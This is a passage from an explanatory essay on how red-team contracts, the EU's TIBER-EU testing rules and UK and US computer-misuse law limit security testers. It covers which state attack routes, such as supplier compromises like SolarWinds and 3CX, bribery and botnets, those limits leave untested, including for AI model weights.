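# Rules of engagement and scope exclusions in security red-team contracts, and the state attack routes they leave untested

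## What a red-team contract permits and forbids

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would. The team may send staff deceptive emails, follow someone with a badge into the building, or look for a path from a receptionist's computer to the payment system. Banks, governments and technology companies hire red teams to find out whether their defences would stop an intruder and whether anyone would notice one in time.

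A red-team contract lists the systems testers may touch and the things they may not do. State attackers (intelligence services, military units, or groups working for them) are not bound by such a contract, and they have used some of the methods that testers must avoid, such as bribing an employee or breaking in through a supplier that never agreed to the test. An organisation can therefore do well in a red-team test and still know very little about the attack routes (sequences of steps by which an attacker could reach the target) that depend on those methods. This gap matters mainly to organisations that hold something a foreign government wants.

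### Penetration tests and red-team tests

A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise, though people use the two terms loosely. It is an authorised attack, usually on one system or environment, meant to find technical weaknesses. The tester works through a list of network addresses or a single web application. The price can be set per address. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide by working testers called the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), gives the example of a client who wants 100 addresses tested for $100,000, or $1,000 an address.

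A red-team test sets an objective, such as gaining the power to send a payment from a bank's own system, and leaves the testers to find a way to reach it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs such tests at banks, distinguishes them from penetration tests, which often look at one system in isolation and do not assess a full targeted attack on an entire organisation. The EU's tests are also kept secret from the bank's defenders, known as the blue team, because people who expect an attack watch more closely than they normally would.

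### The paperwork

Three documents govern a typical commercial test. The statement of work sets out the tasks and the hours. The rules of engagement specify which actions the testers may take, when, and who can stop them. The authorisation letter, which PTES calls the "Permission to Test" document, states the scope: the systems, sites and people that the test may touch. It also states that testing can make systems unstable and frees the tester from liability if one crashes. No testing should begin before the client signs this letter. It covers only what the client has the power to allow, and a client cannot give permission on behalf of its cloud provider.

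Much of the advice in PTES is about avoiding accidents. Testers should check that every address really belongs to the client, since a mistyped range might lead them to attack a hospital or a government agency. The client should approve in writing any cover story that testers will use on staff. If the client wants to know how well its service withstands a denial-of-service attack, the testers should try it on an identical copy that is not in live use. Testers who gain access to confidential records should often prove it without opening the records, for instance with a screenshot of the database's structure and file permissions. PTES compares this to showing that the vault door was open without taking the money.

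### One test from start to finish

The EU's tests of financial firms make a good model because the rules are public and unusually detailed. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires certain firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", its term for red-team tests. A Commission regulation, in force since July 2025, sets out the detailed procedure and follows TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes. The Maltese financial regulator (MFSA) reports in *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* that firms had been taking TIBER tests voluntarily since May 2018. Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada have their own schemes, and MFSA found the British and Canadian ones closest to the EU's.

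Suppose a bank is so large that its failure would hurt the wider economy. Its test begins with a written notice from the authority. The bank then has three months to submit a project plan, appoint someone to lead the test and choose a code name. It also sets up a control team, the few people in the bank who know of the test, manage its risks and can halt it. They need to be senior enough that security alarms are ultimately escalated to them, because otherwise an analyst who spots the testers might call the police.

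The bank's management body must approve a scope document within six months of the notice. The document lists the bank's critical functions, such as payments, and the computer systems that support them. For every system in scope, the control team sets at least one flag, an agreed objective that the testers try to reach. The flag on a payment system might be the ability to alter a transfer. A big bank has more critical functions than one test can cover, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) suggests a maximum of ten. The bank must explain in the document why it left any others out.

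The bank also hires an outside intelligence firm and, in most cases, outside testers. The European Commission wants at least three people on an external red team: a manager with five years' experience and two others with two years each. The intelligence firm typically spends about four weeks working out who would attack the bank and what they could learn about it. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and careless posts by employees. The control team's leader then picks at least three attack scenarios, one of which may be based on an invented future threat.

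The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which includes the conduct rules for the individual test. The plan must specify which techniques the testers may and may not use, including the ethical boundaries for social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It must also schedule leg-ups, which are access or information given to testers so that they can continue past a step they could not complete. For example, if the deceptive emails all fail, the control team might give the testers an ordinary employee's login after an agreed date. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks the testers to write down what each leg-up involves, who grants it and by when. The control team should not hand over the flag itself or switch off security controls.

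The attack then lasts at least 12 weeks, not counting the time spent writing the plan and the report. The testers log everything they do and report to the control team at least once a week. Where possible, they tell it in advance which web domains and files they will use, so that it can distinguish them from a real intruder. If the blue team catches them, the control team looks for a way to continue in secret. If a live service is in danger, the control team's leader can suspend the test. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team may finish the exercise together in the open. The European Commission counts that time towards the 12 weeks, so a test can meet the minimum with less than 12 weeks of covert attack.

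Four weeks after the attack ends, the testers deliver a report on the flags they reached or missed, the paths that worked or failed, and the leg-ups they received. The blue team writes its own report, and the two sides replay the attack step by step. The bank then writes a summary and a repair plan, and the authority issues an attestation. If the bank uses every deadline in full, the process takes well over a year.

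The ECB says explicitly that the test does not end in a "pass or fail". Boards and outsiders will still be tempted to read the attestation as a pass, but it contains too little information to support that. The European Commission requires it to include the dates, the length of the attack phase, the functions in scope and which of them went untested, but not which techniques were forbidden. Those are in the test plan, so someone who reads only the attestation will not learn, for example, that the testers were not allowed to use bribery.

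### Limits on targets and limits on conduct

An exclusion is a target or an action that the contract forbids. The two are easy to confuse because the same documents list both. A contract can exclude an action by allowing testers to deceive a helpdesk worker over the phone but not to bribe that worker. It can exclude a target by allowing them to exploit a software flaw on the bank's server but not on an identical server that belongs to a supplier.

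A client can often remove a limit on targets by getting one more signature, but no signature can authorize testers to threaten somebody's family. The ECB recommends that banks write their supplier contracts to allow testing on the supplier's equipment. When several financial firms test a shared technology supplier together, the European Commission requires at least one scenario to include that supplier's systems.

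The EU scheme allows a fairly wide range of targets. The flags are on critical systems, but the ECB lets testers use the bank's entire computing infrastructure as a way in or a stepping stone. Subject to legal review, they may collect employees' passwords, search criminal marketplaces for data about staff and customers, and send people into the bank under false identities. With the bank's formal consent, they may also break into its premises to plant a device, as long as they stay within the law.

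The ECB also acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and are not bound by the testers' "moral, ethical and legal boundaries". This is one reason banks give testers leg-ups, which should consist of information an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without those boundaries. In effect, the bank provides what a forbidden act would have yielded, and the test resumes from the next step. It is harder to say whether this makes up for leaving out the act itself.

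### The prohibitions side by side

Two lists set the outer limits for the bank's testers, one in Article 7(1)(i) of the Commission's regulation and the other in section 4.1.4 of the TIBER-EU framework, which covers what contracts with testers should contain.

| Subject | European Commission, Article 7(1)(i) | ECB, section 4.1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | No unauthorised destruction, at the bank or its technology suppliers | No unauthorised destruction |
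| Data and systems | No uncontrolled modification, at the bank or its technology suppliers | No uncontrolled modification |
| Critical functions | No intentional harm to their continuity | No intentional harm to their continuity |
| Out-of-scope systems | No unauthorised inclusion | No unauthorised inclusion |
| Test results | No unauthorised disclosure | No unauthorised disclosure |
| Blackmail | Not on the list | Banned |
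| Threats to employees | Not on the list | Banned |
| Bribes to employees | Not on the list | Banned |

The words "unauthorised" and "uncontrolled" let the control team approve some actions that would otherwise be forbidden. Testers do change systems during a test, for example by installing backdoors, which they have to remove afterwards. The rule on critical functions has no such exception. As written, testers may not deliberately interrupt payments, even if the control team wants them to. Both documents treat an accidental crash on a live system as a risk to manage.

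Yet the intelligence report for every test must include at least one scenario in which an attacker compromises the availability of a service, so the testers have to plan an attack they cannot carry out. Presumably they get to the point where they could take the service down, show that they got there, and stop. This tests whether an attacker could get that far, but provides little evidence of how the bank would cope with the outage.

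The regulation does not mention bribery or blackmail, but that does not make them legal or permissible in a test. The European Commission expects testers to respect "ethical and legal boundaries", and a test plan must specify the boundaries for social engineering. The most likely reason the regulation's list is shorter is that Article 7 is about managing the risks that a test creates for the bank. Its five items all concern the bank's equipment, data, services and secrets, while the additions in section 4.1.4 protect people. Those additions name employees but not relatives. However, the list is open-ended, and the ECB separately prohibits illegal and unethical acts, whether or not they are listed.

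The two lists also differ in force. A bank's control team must ensure that testers comply with Article 7. The TIBER-EU list describes what contracts "should include", so bribery is explicitly banned only if the bank's contract includes the ban.

Ordinary commercial contracts vary more. PTES gives testers questions to settle with the client, such as whether they may use lock picks, whether local law allows it, whether the building's guards are armed, and who owns the security cameras. It has no fixed list of banned acts, so two clients who follow it can end up with quite different prohibitions. Companies with their own red teams add rules, as the software company GitLab does for laptops and homes.

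The item about out-of-scope systems probably excludes more than any other on the two lists, because it forbids testers from touching anything the scope document leaves out. Even if neither list names them, testers must stay away from systems the bank does not own, such as an employee's personal phone, a spouse's email account, or the telephone network that carries the bank's login codes.

### Model weights and RAND's security levels

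AI companies have a more serious version of the bank's problem, because the thing they most need to protect is a file. It contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled out weights because they hold the result of all the data, computing power and algorithmic improvements that went into training. A thief who copies them needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

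RAND proposed five security levels for AI model weights, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop. At SL1 those are amateurs. SL2 adds professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL4 system would probably stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies, and an SL5 system would probably stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. For red-teaming, SL3 calls for an elite external team that also tests for insider threats, and SL4 calls for testing experience with intelligence agencies.

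The same study lists 38 methods of attack. The experts RAND consulted rated eight of them as feasible for states but probably infeasible for anyone below the level of a state agency. RAND also warns that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. This is the basic problem with exclusions, because even twelve weeks of excellent work on a company's network would not show whether an engineer would accept a bribe.

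The table below lists the usual exclusions and the attack routes each one leaves untested. It omits the ban on disclosing results, which protects the client and doesn't block any route. The examples come from RAND, which collected them to show that the methods work and did not attribute every one to a state.

| Usual exclusion | Limit on | Route left untested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' systems | Targets | Enter through software or a contractor that the organisation trusts | The SolarWinds hack, which reached Microsoft, Intel and US government departments |
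| Cloud hosts | Targets | Steal a provider's key and forge its customers' logins | The Storm-0558 attack on Outlook accounts |
| Employees' own devices, accounts and homes | Targets | Infect a device outside the office and use what it reveals | Spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Bribery | Conduct | Pay an insider | Two US Navy sailors, arrested in 2023 over bribes from China |
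| Threats and blackmail | Conduct | Frighten an insider into helping | Russia's alleged threats to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers |
| Outages and destruction | Conduct | Break a vital service, so that staff bypass defences while they repair it | No named case; RAND describes the method |
| Violence and unlawful entry | Conduct | Take the building by force | Armed soldiers in data centres on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup |

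## Computer-misuse law and the limits of a client's consent

Most of what a red team does would be a crime without permission. In Britain and the United States, guessing a password, copying a file and installing a backdoor are offences without permission from someone entitled to give it. The client's signed letter gives that permission, but only for machines the client controls.

### How permission makes hacking lawful

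Britain's main hacking statute is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. For the basic offence, in section 1, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant made a computer do something, intending to access a program or data on that computer or another one, that the access was unauthorised, and that the defendant knew this at the time. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, because typing a guess into a login page already makes a computer do something. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

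Under section 17, a person's access is unauthorised if they have no right to control access of that kind and no consent from anyone who does. A client who signs a testing contract gives that consent, so the prosecutor can't prove that the access was unauthorised. The prosecutor must also prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised, which gives testers some protection for honest mistakes. If a client lists somebody else's address by mistake, a tester who trusts the list has this protection only until they learn of the error.

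Good motives are no defence under computer-misuse law. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal and then begun to suspect that its website was fake. He altered the site's web address to check whether he could reach directories not meant for visitors. The judge expressed regret and fined him £400, plus £600 in costs.

Heavier penalties apply when someone does damage. Section 3 carries up to ten years in prison for an unauthorised act by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. A section that Parliament added in 2015 allows a life sentence for the worst cases, such as an attack that endangers lives.

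The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. It applies to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which means nearly everything on the internet. Separate provisions cover damage.

Congress never defined "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and courts have disagreed for decades about where permission ends. The Supreme Court settled part of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was allowed to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Under the ruling, liability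 depends on whether the "gates" to a part of the computer are up or down for that person.

The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or can also be a contract. That matters for testers because rules of engagement are a contract. Suppose the rules let a tester onto a payroll server but forbid opening the salary files. An American tester who opens them has broken the contract and may also have committed a federal crime. British law is stricter. In 1999 the House of Lords heard the case of an American Express analyst who was allowed to view the accounts assigned to her but had looked at others. It ruled that permission to see some data did not extend to other data of the same kind.

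### Whose signature counts

A company uses many computers that it does not control. Its email may run on a cloud provider's machines, its payroll may belong to a contractor, and its website may share a server with unrelated sites. The company can let testers try its own accounts and settings, as far as its contract with the provider allows, but it cannot authorize tests of the provider's underlying system. Some cloud hosts publish standing permission for certain tests, which gives testers the provider's consent in addition to the company's.

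After checking who owns each address, a careful tester also checks whether the person signing the authorization letter has authority to consent for the owner, and whether the letter covers the planned action on the planned dates. The tester repeats these checks whenever a connection leads from a listed machine to an unlisted one.

Testers often illustrate the limits of a client's consent with a case from Iowa. In September 2019 two employees of Coalfire, an American security company, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test its security, and they carried a genuine letter of authorisation. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff believed the state could not authorise a break-in there. His deputies arrested both men for burglary, and prosecutors did not drop the last charges until January 2020.

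In 2016 an American federal appeals court decided a similar dispute about a password. David Nosal had left an executive search firm, which then revoked his access to its database. He and his associates got back in with the login of his former assistant, who still worked there and was willing to help. The court upheld his conviction because an employee with a password had no authority to let in people whom the firm had shut out.

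The same court decided a civil case that year between Facebook and Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social-media accounts in one place. Power had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but the court held that this was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power in writing to stop. A red team is in much the same position as Power when its client has an account on someone else's system.

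### Interception needs other people's consent

Testers who get inside a network often capture traffic, because it can contain passwords. This is covered by a second set of laws, which protect the people communicating as well as the owner of the equipment.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offence to intercept a communication during transmission without lawful authority. Transmission includes the time a message spends stored on the system, so reading an email in a mailbox can count as interception. The Act makes an exception for private networks, so a bank can let testers capture traffic on its own office network without anyone committing the offence, although a sender or recipient could still sue in some circumstances. The bank cannot give the same permission for the public network that carries an employee's home broadband, where testers would generally need the consent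 of both sender and recipient.

The US Wiretap Act is looser, since one party's consent is normally enough. But a company isn't automatically a party to its employees' conversations, which is one reason American employers have staff agree to monitoring when they log in. A tester who phones a helpdesk pretending to be a locked-out employee is a party to the call and can usually record it under federal law. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording, and asking the helpdesk worker for consent would undermine the deception.

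A client can deal with much of this through staff policies and by telling testers to filter what they capture. But it can't consent on behalf of the customers, relatives and suppliers its staff talk to, whereas a state that taps telephone networks does so without seeking consent from anyone on the call.

### A password for somebody else's server

Suppose a red team has broken into a manufacturer's network with the manufacturer's permission. In a shared folder, a tester finds a username and password for a server that belongs to a shipping company, one of the manufacturer's partners. Logs on the manufacturer's own machine show that an employee used the login successfully that morning, so the tester has good reason to think it works. The shipping company has not agreed to any test.

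| The tester's next step | UK law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Record the find and tell the control team | Lawful, because the manufacturer controls the folder | Lawful, for the same reason |
| Visit the server's public login page | Probably lawful, as the company invites ordinary visits | Probably lawful, for the same reason |
| Enter the password | An offence under section 1, even if the login fails | An attempted offence if it fails; a completed one if the tester gets in and sees information |
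| Copy the shipping company's files | A further section 1 offence | A further offence under the same provision |
| Delete logs or change settings | Probably a section 3 offence | Probably an offence under the damage provisions |

Using the employee's login doesn't make the tester's access lawful. The shipping company consented to access by that employee, and section 17 requires consent for the person at the keyboard. The *Nosal* decision supports the same conclusion in the United States. The answer might change if the shipping company's contract let the manufacturer create accounts for anyone it chose, because the manufacturer could then give the tester one. Even then, the tester could lawfully use the account only for its intended purpose. If the server is in Germany, German law also applies.

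The testers therefore stop at the second row of the table, and the control team has a few ways to continue. It can ask the shipping company to sign, though this takes time and lets more people know about the test. It can build a copy of the server and let the testers attack that. Or it can assume that an intruder has taken over the shipping company and start the testers from the partner's connection into the manufacturer's network, which the manufacturer does control.

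The last option is the cheapest and probably the most useful to the client, because it tests the client's own defences against a hostile partner. But a state attacker who found the same file would log in, and this option does not test how easily that attacker could compromise the shipping company or whether anyone there would raise the alarm.

### Protection for good faith

Governments have started to protect people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission and report what they find. This raises the question of whether the same protection would let a red team use the shipping company's password.

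In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The findings must be used primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify.

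The tester with the password would have a weak claim to the policy's protection, because the tester would be logging in to get closer to the manufacturer's flag and the policy uses the word "solely". The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and it could be withdrawn at any time. State prosecutors have their own hacking laws. The shipping company could sue under the CFAA if its losses reached $5,000 within a year, and the bill for investigating a suspected break-in can easily pass that.

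Britain has relied on prosecutors' general discretion. In Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a researcher describes telling a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. It is hard to buy insurance or instruct junior staff on the basis of such an informal assurance.

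The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of security companies and others, has been pressing since 2020 for a defence in the Computer Misuse Act. Its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) reports that 71% of threat-intelligence researchers in its 2023 survey worried about breaking the Act by accident. Simon Whittaker, a consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his front door after wrongly connecting his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack (*Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). The survey was run by a campaign for reform, and it measures worry rather than how often honest researchers end up in court.

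CyberUp proposed two changes. The first would redefine "unauthorised" so that access would be lawful if the person reasonably believed the owner would have agreed to it, had the owner known the circumstances and the reasons. The second would add a defence to sections 1 and 3 for acts necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Courts would consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, and whether the person tried to limit that harm and was honest and competent.

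This wording might give the tester with the password an argument, because many companies would want to know that their password was in a partner's shared folder. But the control team could have called the shipping company and asked, and a court would presumably ask why it didn't.

The government was slow to agree. Patrick Vallance had recommended a public-interest defence when he was the government's chief scientific adviser, but as science minister in January 2025 he rejected amendments on the subject, saying criminals could use them as a loophole. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported that on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who find and report flaws, if they meet certain safeguards.

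Members of both houses then tried to make the government act on its promise sooner by amending bills already before Parliament. In a Commons committee in February 2026, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the question was no longer whether to reform the Act but how. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) shows that the sponsors then backed down. In the Lords a week later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Katz said that the government was working on a "limited defence" to section 1 alone. Lord Fuller feared that even this could become a hacker's charter. Lord Katz answered that officials were drawing up the safeguards with both system owners and security companies.

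The King's Speech in May 2026 placed the reform in a planned National Security Bill. A week later, Recorded Future News reported details from people briefed on the plan. The defence would cover only scanning, meaning automated checks of internet-facing systems. Researchers who found a flaw would have to stop without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to do the work themselves. Officials reportedly estimated that about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry were accredited.

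Critics quoted in the article say the proposal would leave out most of the people who find flaws, including academics, hobbyists and staff at small companies. They also say a report without proof is nearly worthless, because owners usually want evidence before they act. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, called the proposal "much narrower" than researchers had hoped and objected to tying protection to a person's credentials. The plan reportedly leaves open whether work by an AI agent would count, a gap that matters now that AI agents have entered strangers' systems during tests.

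The Home Office replied that the bill would balance legitimate research against national security, and that it was still refining the proposal. The government worries that criminals would also claim a broad defence. CyberUp and its allies point to Belgium, France and the Netherlands, which protect researchers, and to Portugal, which wrote a protection into law in 2025. The industry says that none of Britain's main competitors has reported trouble convicting criminals as a result. The most restrictive details come from unnamed sources and may have changed since, but they fit what Lord Katz told the Lords, and Ellis made her criticism on the record.

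In the summer of 2026, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the bill as "forthcoming". Parliament has since passed a different law with a very similar name, the *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026). According to the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), that law deals with the designation of bodies involved in foreign threats and with related offences. That scope leaves little room for a defence for security researchers.

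The outcome may matter less to red teams than campaigners suggest. Red teams already have consent to test anything inside the agreed scope. The defence described in May would let an accredited tester go outside that scope to scan the shipping company's server, but would require the tester to stop well before entering the password.

### What states allow their own hackers

The CFAA does not prohibit any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law-enforcement or intelligence agency. Other laws determine what counts as lawfully authorised, and they do not generally require the consent of the computer's owner.

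In Britain, a minister can issue a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act for an intelligence service to carry out "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking, once a judicial commissioner has approved the decision. The warrant makes lawful what the Computer Misuse Act would otherwise forbid. The government's code of practice allows for operations against people who are of no intelligence interest in themselves, and calls this "intended intrusion", as distinct from collateral intrusion. Such a person might be a network administrator whose laptop leads to someone who is of interest. A red team would need the administrator's consent to hack the same laptop.

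These exemptions have limits. Recorded Future News' sources said the government had acknowledged in meetings that the Computer Misuse Act was holding back the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The sources suspected that the reform was meant mainly to fix this. A warrant suits an operation against a known target better than it suits routine searches for weak systems.

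An exemption also applies only in the country that grants it. A Chinese officer who hacks an American bank commits a crime under the CFAA even if Chinese law permits it, and a British officer who hacks a ministry in Beijing likewise breaks Chinese law. In practice, the victim's country has to catch the hacker to enforce its law. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none of them has appeared in an American court.

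State hackers run more risk of arrest when they travel abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for a branch of China's Ministry of State Security while employed by a private company. He denies it. His case is unusual enough that most state hackers can probably ignore it if they stay in their own country. A commercial tester would be very easy to find, because he or she has an office, a named employer and a signed contract.

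### Hiding behind strangers' routers

One route that depends on this freedom is to take over ordinary people's devices and attack through them. The owners aren't the target and usually don't notice.

Flax Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group that has spied mainly on organisations in Taiwan. American agencies say the group used a botnet, a network of infected devices under one operator's control, run by Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing. The operators broke into home routers, internet cameras, video recorders and storage drives, many of them through known flaws the owners had not fixed. In a joint advisory, the FBI, the National Security Agency and their foreign partners reported that the botnet had more than 260,000 infected devices in June 2024, nearly half of them in the United States. The operators' database held more than 1.2 million records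 of devices infected then or earlier.

The devices are useful to attackers because of their internet addresses. If an attacker connects to an American company from a server in China, the company may block the connection automatically. If the attacker goes through an infected router a few streets from the office, the connection looks like an employee working from home in the company's logs. Blocking that router achieves little when the attacker has thousands more, and tracing the attack leads investigators to a family that knows nothing about it.

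In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up the botnet. The FBI had taken control of the operators' servers and sent commands that disabled the malicious software on the infected devices. A court warrant allowed it to do this without first asking the devices' owners. The companies that had been attacked through those devices could not lawfully have done the same.

A red team can't take over strangers' routers, because it would need every owner's consent. It can imitate part of the effect by renting ordinary home broadband lines near the client's offices, or by asking volunteers to let traffic pass through their connections, to see whether the client's monitoring notices a login from a plausible address. Some services that sell access to home connections have run on devices whose owners never knowingly agreed, so testers should be careful with such companies. A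 test with a few dozen rented lines can show whether a company relies too heavily on blocking foreign addresses, but not how its analysts would handle an attacker who uses a fresh address for every connection.

### Companies and flaws that a state can demand

Governments can also get what they need by ordering someone to hand it over. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help.

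Lawyers disagree about how far the Chinese state can compel companies to help it. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, gave American regulators an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law does not allow the state to make companies plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the opinion concentrated on the text of the law and neglected how power works in China, where a company has little chance of refusing a security agency and winning in court. Clarke's point seems more important for a company assessing its risks, because an attacker needs the supplier's cooperation, and whether a court would have upheld the order makes little difference.

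Like China, the United States has such powers. Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A European company assessing its suppliers might reasonably worry about both countries.

China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, are more specific. A company that makes network products must report a flaw in one of them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Two days is rarely enough to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry may know of a working way into a product while its customers are still exposed. Such a flaw is nearly as dangerous to them as a zero-day, which is a flaw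 that the vendor doesn't know about and that has no fix.

In November 2021, soon after the rules took effect, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used worldwide, and told the foundation that maintains it. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry.

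The sharing of these reports is fairly well documented, but it is harder to establish whether they are used in attacks. A 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the reports pass from the industry ministry to other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, which it said probably reflected the first full year of the rules. The link to particular attacks is an inference, because Chinese groups were good at finding flaws before 2021 and outsiders cannot see which flaws came from the ministry's files.

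A client can't give its testers the power to make a firewall manufacturer hand over its unpublished flaws. Buying one on the private market is expensive, and it leaves the manufacturer's other customers exposed for as long as the testers keep the flaw secret. The usual substitute is a leg-up, in which the control team gives the testers administrator access to the firewall, as though they had used an unknown flaw to get in. This is probably the better test for a company that holds model weights, because such a company should assume that a capable state will sometimes have an unknown flaw to use. The leg-up tests whether the next barrier holds and whether anyone notices an intruder who set off no alarm on the way in.

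## Suppliers and software dependencies

A firewall maker can get into its customers' networks without exploiting an unknown flaw, because customers install whatever updates it sends them. Many other suppliers have similar access. A payroll contractor logs in every month, and most programs contain free code written by volunteers the user has never met. A state attacker that takes over one of these suppliers gains that supplier's access.

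### Why testers stop at the supplier's boundary

As with the shipping company's server, a tester who finds a working login to a supplier's system must not use it unless the supplier agrees to the test, and suppliers have good reasons to refuse.

Suppose a red team working for a hospital finds a login to the support system of the company that makes the hospital's scheduling software. The system probably also holds other hospitals' records, which the supplier has promised to keep confidential. If the supplier's staff notice the testers, they can't tell that the intrusion is harmless and might disconnect every customer while they investigate. The supplier may also run the system in another country, where the hospital's letter authorizing the test would do little to help a tester who was arrested.

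A software company with ten thousand customers can't host a red-team test for each of them. Large suppliers usually offer an auditor's report instead. The auditor checks whether certain controls exist and work as described, but not whether a skilled attacker could get around them.

The people who maintain free software usually have no contract with its users. In 2021 researchers at the University of Minnesota described an experiment in which they sent deliberately flawed changes to Linux developers to see whether reviewers would catch them. The developers had not agreed to take part. When more dubious changes arrived from the university that spring, a senior maintainer banned the whole institution from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

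### How states have used suppliers

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network. Orion often holds passwords for the machines it monitors, which makes it very useful to a spy. The US and British governments attribute the operation against SolarWinds to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The hackers were inside SolarWinds' network by September 2019. That autumn they added some harmless code to an Orion release, apparently as a rehearsal. In February 2020 they put a program on the build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished product. Each time the server built Orion, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. A developer who checked the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its digital certificate, as it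 did with every release, so customers' computers accepted it.

Customers began installing the altered updates in March 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then looked up a web address that contained the victim's network name in coded form. The hackers used these lookups to identify who had installed the update and to choose which victims to pursue.

SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of that number. Most of the other customers probably escaped because the SVR was not interested in them, rather than because their defences were good.

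The operation came to light because the hackers also broke into FireEye, a security company, and stole the tools its red team used on clients. FireEye's investigators traced the break-in to Orion in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered updates went out.

In 2023 investigators found that hackers had used one altered program to tamper with another. Trading Technologies had retired its futures-trading program X_TRADER in 2020 but still offered it for download in 2022. Hackers replaced the installer with one that contained a backdoor. An employee of 3CX, which makes software for office phone calls, installed this version on a personal computer. The hackers took the employee's work login from that computer, entered 3CX's network and reached the build servers for its Windows and Mac apps. In March 2023, 3CX's customers received a backdoored app.

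Mandiant, the security firm 3CX hired, attributed the operation to a group with suspected links to North Korea. 3CX said that more than 600,000 companies used its products. As with SolarWinds, the hackers followed up on very few of them. The security company Kaspersky found a second, more capable backdoor on fewer than ten machines, and observed that the hackers were especially interested in cryptocurrency firms.

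Testers would have struggled to cover this route even if many companies had signed permissions. A customer of 3CX would have needed permission from 3CX and then from Trading Technologies. But Trading Technologies said it had no business relationship with 3CX, so a complete list of 3CX's suppliers would not have included it.

The largest theft by this method took place in February 2025. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. They did this through a website run by a supplier, Safe. The theft took a little over two weeks:

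1. On 4 February hackers took control of a Safe developer's Mac, probably by persuading the developer to run a fake stock-trading project.
2. They stole temporary login tokens for Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, which let them in without the developer's second authentication factor.
3. On 19 February they altered the code of Safe's website. The new code did nothing for almost all of Safe's users and took effect only for Bybit's wallet.
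4. On 21 February Bybit's signers opened the site to approve a routine transfer. The screen showed the transfer they expected, but the instruction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.
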